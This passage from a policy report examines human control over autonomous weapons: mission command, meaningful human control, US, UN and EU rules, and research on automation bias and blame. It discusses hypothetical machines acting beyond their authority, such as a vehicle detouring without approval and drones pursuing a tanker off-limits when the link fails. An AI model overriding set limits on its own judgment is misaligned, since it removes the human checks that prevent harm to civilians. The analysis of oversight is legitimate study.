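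The practical argument against close control is that it needs a dependable radio link, which an enemy can jam, and sacrifices some of the speed that makes autonomy useful. An operator who calls a play chooses from manoeuvres that the designers have prepared, while an operator who states an intent also relies on the machine to work out what to do when no prepared manoeuvre fits.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional casualty evacuation. A commander sends a badly wounded soldier to hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle, choosing a partly covered route from three that its software proposes. The orders put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would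 add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't reach the commander, so it starts the detour without approval, which the commander gives partway through.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as what a good human subordinate would do, and for an ambulance they are probably right. The same reasoning is dangerous for a weapon. Suppose the drones over the supply road need permission to leave it, and a fuel tanker turns off towards a village just as the link fails. If their software ranks the commander's purpose above that limit, they will follow the tanker without permission when nobody can stop them. Deveraux, by contrast, reads American policy as requiring a weapon to self-destruct or return to base if it can't complete its mission within its limits and can't reach a person for new orders. A commander using intent with weapons would therefore have to specify which limits the machine may relax and which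 it may never cross.

Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't fit machines, because a vehicle can't trust its commander. They think the commander's confidence in the vehicle's performance may be enough if the vehicle is reliable and humans continue to oversee it.

They are more optimistic about the other principles they assess. Bunker's 2020 assessment gave a mixed verdict on whether machines could share an understanding of the mission, follow intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four verdicts to yes, though for initiative only within set bounds. Much of their support comes from the evacuation story, in which the vehicle's success is assumed. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only in humans and have not yet defined what it would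 mean for a machine.

That gap matters because a statement of intent leaves out a lot. An officer told to stop the enemy's fuel would normally know not to destroy a tanker parked outside a hospital. Someone would have to make sure a drone's software applied the same limit.

### A philosophical test of control

*Meaningful human control* is the disputed standard that people must have real, not nominal, control over the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to make this standard precise. They drew on philosophical accounts of when people control their own actions, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

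Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts changed in a way that mattered morally, the system's behaviour should change too. One example is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It was tracking the background instead of the animal, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

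Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be present at the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to steer when they crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account therefore allows human judgment to come before launch. They disagree with writers who insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They also reject Roorda's argument that commanders keep control simply by following NATO's targeting procedures, because a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that the commander does.

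#### The supply road again

The commander's reason for the mission is to stop enemy supplies, but the drones respond to groups of three or more vehicles. Suppose 20 such groups use the road each night and 19 are military, so the rule is wrong 5% of the time. Then people start to flee a nearby town, adding 20 groups of cars and buses. Now 21 of the 40 groups are civilian, and the drones still attack them. A pair of ammunition lorries could pass unharmed. The rule fails the tracking condition for much the same reason as the wolf software, because it responds to something that only usually accompanies what matters.

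Better recognition software is one remedy. Another is to change the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest this for self-driving cars, which could be given lanes without cyclists or pedestrians. Similarly, a force could use the drones only on a road closed to civilians, though this is harder to ensure when the enemy controls the road.

Two of Deveraux's pillars help with tracing. Certification supplies technical understanding, and authority makes clear who is responsible. But the tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. A certified operator might know that the software can't tell a bus from an army lorry but regard the decision as the commander's, while the commander accepts responsibility but thinks the software can tell them apart. Both pillars seem to be in place, yet nobody satisfies the condition. To meet it, either the commander has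 to learn the weapon's limits, or the operator has to share the responsibility and be willing to object.

An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses the drones to hit civilians is in control of them under these conditions, and so can be blamed for a deliberate crime.

### When the situation changes after launch

The user of a weapon that finds its own targets doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the core problem. A house may stop being a military target when the soldiers in it leave, or civilians may move in beside one that still is. The law requires attackers to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but this may never become apparent if nobody is watching.

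The usual reply is to set the same limits as for automatic air defences, on area, duration and kinds of target. Suppose drones search open country where civilian vehicles that fit the target description turn up at random, on average once per 100 square kilometres per hour. The expected number of such encounters is

rate × area × time

and the limits have a large effect.

| Limits on the search | Expected civilian encounters | Chance of at least one |
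|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for six hours | 6 | Over 99% |
| 100 km² for one hour | 1 | 63% |
| 10 km² for one hour | 0.1 | About 10% |
| The same, with a description that fits a tenth as many civilian vehicles | 0.01 | About 1% |

The Pentagon's worry about longer missions and larger areas was therefore reasonable. But the figures depend on civilians arriving independently of one another, whereas people fleeing a battle arrive together, and the battle may begin after launch.

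Under tight limits, these weapons also find fewer enemy vehicles. They are attractive mainly because the user doesn't need to know exactly where the target is. According to Paul Scharre, whom Deveraux cites, earlier versions were so expensive that commanders would have hesitated to fire them without a known target. Cheap drones remove that hesitation, and commanders may be tempted to send them over larger areas.

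Recall is the other common reply. Deveraux points out that an operator could switch off an airborne minefield to let neutral traffic through, which nobody can do with buried mines. But his plan lets the drones continue without a radio link, when an operator couldn't recall them. A time limit is cruder but would still work then. Relying on recall also puts the human back on the loop, with all the difficulties of watching for something rare.

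### Authorising behaviour that nobody can predict

If software wrongly flags a man as armed but only advises a person, that person can look at the video and see that the man has no weapon. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers the same software controlling an autonomous weapon. The weapon could attack him, and beyond radio range there might be nobody to stop it. The users may also have been unable to foresee the mistake, because it came from a quirk in the training data.

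Testing gives a commander some idea of what to expect. If software makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

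A weapon that keeps learning after activation is even harder to judge before launch, because it may no longer behave like the system that passed the tests. Boulanin and colleagues report that critics call such weapons "unpredictable by design". Freezing the software before launch avoids this problem, although the surroundings can still produce surprises. Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to predict a machine's actions in every situation, so they propose shaping its choices through constraints and preferences, and having commanders train with it to learn its limits.

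A stronger reply is that a commander may not need to predict what a weapon will do if everything it could do is acceptable. Deveraux cites an American paper, submitted to the UN talks in 2018, that describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. If the whole complex is a lawful target, using the weapon there resembles shelling the area with artillery, and it hardly matters which building the software selects.

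This means relying on the boundary rather than the software. The boundary has to hold even if target recognition fails, so engineers should not leave it to the same learned software. It also has to be right. In Minab, a weapon confined to the naval base as the outdated American database described it could have attacked the school without breaking any of its limits.

The reply works best where there are few civilians. The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR mine lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and fired a torpedo at them, but ignored surface ships. Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude, but in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) he argues that they can't replace human judgment in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

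In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos gave permission to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed him to the enemy. Two Rangers were wounded. Human judgment at the moment of attack failed even though he had air support, radios and elite troops. This is a good reason to give such a leader better information, as Ramos suggests, but it doesn't show that an order written hours earlier would have done better.

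### Where human involvement is lost

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe how a person's part in a decision changes across five levels of autonomy.

| Level | The human's role | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Makes the decision using the machine's analysis | Too much confidence in the data |
| 2. Advisory | Decides, but among options the machine has ranked | The ranking narrows the choice before the person starts to think |
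| 3. Supervisory | Oversees and can intervene | Passive watching |
| 4. Conditional | Designs the system and authorises its missions | Responsibility spreads across many people |
| 5. High | Sets strategy, away from the moment of action | Nobody can say clearly who caused the outcome |

The drones over the supply road are at level 4, where human authority has moved "upstream" into design and authorisation. Deveraux would say that judgment has only changed place. Annett and Giordano agree that it has not disappeared, but they see a loss because nobody deliberates at the point of action. They think risk rises when human engagement weakens, and that more autonomy doesn't have to cause this.

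Their proposed remedy, SYNTHComm, adjusts the level of autonomy to the mission and its risks. It requires human approval when a situation crosses a set threshold, clear explanations of the machine's outputs, and records that investigators can check. On the supply road, a drone might need approval before attacking an unusually long column of vehicles. If it couldn't reach anyone, it would have to hold fire, so some enemy convoys would get through. Annett and Giordano offer no experiment showing where the thresholds should be or whether people would use the checkpoints well.

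Their table also shows a weakness in the case for judging before launch. A mission can involve several levels at once. The staff who choose the road, the hours and the target description may be choosing from a list ranked by software, which is level 2. Planning normally allows more time than a veto, but an officer with many missions to authorise can be as rushed as one approving single targets. Each of that officer's decisions also covers every vehicle that uses the road for hours afterwards.

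## What directives, laws and treaty talks require of the human

American policy, the UN drafts and the EU's AI Act deal almost entirely with the human supervisor's controls, information and training. A rule could also require evidence that supervisors who have these things actually stop mistakes.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the judgment can come before launch, so a commander who approves a search area and a target description could meet the requirement without seeing a target.

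The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and it sets out how officials approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Officials sometimes make it sound stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

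The directive's more definite requirements concern the machine. Tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.

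The policy sets no pass mark for how often operators must catch the weapon's mistakes.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are in both groups. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. This rule could cover a software update that introduces unfamiliar errors, but a smaller update could still make an operator's mental model wrong without requiring a review.

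Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. During such attacks, an operator may have only seconds to use a veto. The exemption has some justification, since these systems mostly fire at missiles and some have been in service for decades. However, Patriot crews in 2003 shot down friendly aircraft that they had mistaken for missiles.

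Since the directive excludes software that only proposes targets, it also requires no test of how well officers review those proposals.

### A late revision and an unfinished bill

President Trump wanted the directive updated by early September 2026, but the 2023 version was still the latest public one in early December. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast and take people out of targeting decisions. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he expected the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should put the human's central role into law.

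The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something like this in June, in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- let operators supervise them, and intervene or end an attack
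- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- give operators adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep lethal force under human authority.

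The Arms Control Association sees the list as an attempt to define human judgment, while NOTUS writes that the bill doesn't detail what that judgment would look like. The two descriptions are compatible because the list covers the equipment an operator must have, but not what the operator must know or how much time they must have to decide. It also leaves open whether a drone that flies beyond radio range still "allows" supervision.

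A database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses may be the bill's most useful provision for finding out whether supervision works. If units recorded who stopped each near miss, and how, the Pentagon could compare the mistakes operators caught with those they let through. The bill also gives the Pentagon's operational testing office a large role, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

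None of this is law yet. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering additions to the defence bill in early December. The final version could drop or rewrite the human-judgment provisions.

### The UN draft

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on possible rules for these weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, held that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the weapons' use and effects within international law.

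The draft listed measures for achieving this. Deveraux's hypothetical drones over a supply road show what they might involve.

| What states should ensure | How the supply-road mission might comply |
|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | A commander and a lawyer review the mission before launch |
| Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting targets, time, area and number of attacks | The drones attack only vehicles that fit a description, for six hours and at most ten times |
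| The weapon can't significantly change its mission without a person | The drones can't widen their own target description |
| People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself | Each drone self-destructs when its time runs out |
| The weapon stays within a set perimeter and attacks only military objects | The drones stay over the road, and planners expect only military traffic |

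This list does not require anyone to watch the drones, because a self-destruct timer can replace a person who could stop them. The second measure requires the most of the commander, but the draft does not define "adequately". If refugees start using the road, as in the earlier example, the draft gives no way to decide whether the commander should have foreseen it.

Under a separate line of the draft, states were to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Even when a weapon acts without a person, this bias can affect the officers who choose the mission from a list ranked by software, or an operator deciding whether to abort. The draft named no particular measure, so a one-hour lecture might satisfy the line, and so might regular tests with planted errors, although only the tests would show whether people were catching mistakes.

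### The order of the words

At the experts' last session, which ended in September 2026, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel thought people would be inclined to read the older phrase as requiring continuous human control, although humans could also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its mission plan and the decision to activate it. Canada preferred the older wording but agreed that control could be indirect and could come before an attack.

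Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon is operating. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh, by contrast, worried that allowing indirect control would make the human's part "merely remote or procedural".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a position between these. It told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. This is closer to the Israeli view than one might expect. The ICRC wanted to make the list of measures compulsory for every autonomous weapon, while Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Even the ICRC noted that the measures set no maximum area or time.

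The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but blamed Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the removal of important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

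### What states agreed in Geneva

The member states met in November to decide what to do with the report. On 21 November, they gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. The conference's president told AFP that the states settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

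The United States wanted voluntary norms instead of a treaty. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia had told an earlier meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. Under that approach, an army could call almost any arrangement human control, and other states would have no agreed standard for disputing it.

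Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in favour of negotiations in September, but part of the difference may come from the coalition's inclusion of states that were only open to negotiating. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers now suggest a process outside the convention, where one country could not block the rest. A treaty made that way might have stronger terms, but the states that make the weapons could decline to join it.

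The Stop Killer Robots coalition argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful human control over it. Whether this is true depends partly on when that control must be exercised. A commander who knowingly launches a weapon that nobody can recall no longer controls it, but can still be to blame for launching it.

The ICRC also wants a binding treaty and said it "regrets" the outcome in November. It wants to ban only those autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus carrying soldiers, the paper's example,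 might have gone back to carrying civilians by the time an autonomous weapon arrives to attack it.

These proposals depend less on the supervisor than a requirement for "judgement and control" does. An inspector can more easily check whether a weapon's target list includes people or buses than whether its operator will notice a mistake, though an army could change the list after the inspection. The ICRC would still require effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. Its limits would not apply to strikes like the one in Minab, where people apparently selected the target.

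### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act describes the human's job in more detail. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring or for assessing creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot unusual behaviour
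- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

This list covers much of the chain from noticing a problem to acting on it, but it doesn't set a required success rate. The closest rule to a numerical standard applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

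Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine why the duty on automation bias is hard to enforce. The Act requires companies to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but awareness is a state of mind, and someone who knows about the bias can still have it. The employer, who sets the workload, may also cause much of the bias, but Article 14 applies mainly to the developer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to draw on current research into how people work with AI.

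The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not have protected anyone whom Lavender or Maven helped to target. Article 14 does not yet bind civilian developers either. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

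### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms in sensitive decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. Research suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, overrule good advice, and don't reliably improve when they get explanations.
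3. The condition therefore gives little protection.
4. It still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies can adopt systems that they would otherwise struggle to justify.
5. When something goes wrong, attention shifts to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis* illustrates the fourth step. The court let judges consider a computer's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court accepted the software partly because judges kept their discretion, but it did not require evidence that judges who read the warnings give the scores the right weight.

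Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The second step is arguably too sweeping. The West Point cadets and Mercado's vehicle operators resisted most wrong advice when they had a good way to check it. These were short experiments with alert participants, so they don't establish that oversight works in daily use. But they show that whether oversight works depends on how it is arranged, which is a good reason to test each arrangement, as Green wants.

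Others defend human oversight for reasons besides accuracy. A person can hear an appeal, take over when the software breaks down, or answer for a decision afterwards. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepted that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposed designing institutions to allow for this, for example by having overseers decide in groups and justify their decisions.

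The fourth step is the hardest to prove, because nobody knows what agencies would have done without the oversight rules. Some might have rejected the software, and others might have used it with no human check. Green's remedy is hard to apply to weapons, since armies keep their capabilities secret. The nearest military equivalent is the Pentagon's senior review. Reviewers could ask how often trained operators stopped planted errors, but the directive does not require them to.

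### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the shift of blame in Green's fifth step. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that an operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

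The Tempe crash is partly a case of blaming the human operator for a wider system's failures. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, despite its weak safety practices. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she had been watching television while supervising the car, so she was partly at fault.

Operators do not always get the blame. Air France 447 is one of Elish's examples, but the French appeals court has since blamed the companies instead of the pilots, and nobody was disciplined for the Patriot attack on the F/A-18. Elish's idea is therefore most useful as a warning to check how much control an operator had before calling an accident human error.

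#### An experiment on felt responsibility

Machine support can also change how responsible the overseer feels. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people recruited online supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights. When a problem arose, such as bad weather, an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

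An AI system greyed out actions that it classified as unsafe. It left participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, the remaining actions always included the one that would save the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

| | One action left | Two, four or six actions left |
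|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility for a crash | Lower | Higher, with no significant difference between these groups |
| Successful decisions in the first nine flights | More | Fewer, with no significant difference between these groups |
| Time to decide | Shorter | Longer, with no significant difference between these groups |

The number of actions had a large effect on responsibility. It accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's ranked answers, as calculated from the published test statistic. People with one action also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation.

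The study's summary reports that people held the AI equally responsible in all groups, but the detailed results show a significant difference between those with one action and those with six. Views of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups.

Participants given one action succeeded more often, but they only had to accept the AI's choice, so their higher success rate is not evidence of better supervision. Narrowing six actions to two should have helped a great deal, since it raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in six to one in two, but Faas and colleagues found no significant improvement. They ask whether the law should require a human at all when a design removes the person's responsibility and gains nothing from their involvement.

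Nobody could have prevented the crash on the last flight, but people who had seen several options felt more responsible for it than people who had seen one. Their sense of responsibility depended on how much choice they appeared to have rather than how much control they had. An operator could come to accept blame for a system's failure in the same way, without anyone imposing it.

An officer approving a single target proposed by software is in a similar position to the participants in the group with one action. However, rejecting every action did not save the drone, and people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, while an officer who rejects a strike can prevent a death. The officer therefore has a more real choice, at least if commanders accept refusals. The participants were also beginners with nothing at stake, and the study did not test whether feeling responsible makes people more careful.

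Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, options that make a person feel in charge but can't change the outcome. For example, a targeting screen could let an officer choose between three weapons, all aimed at the same wrong building. The people inside would be attacked whichever weapon the officer chose, but the record would show that a human had made the decision.
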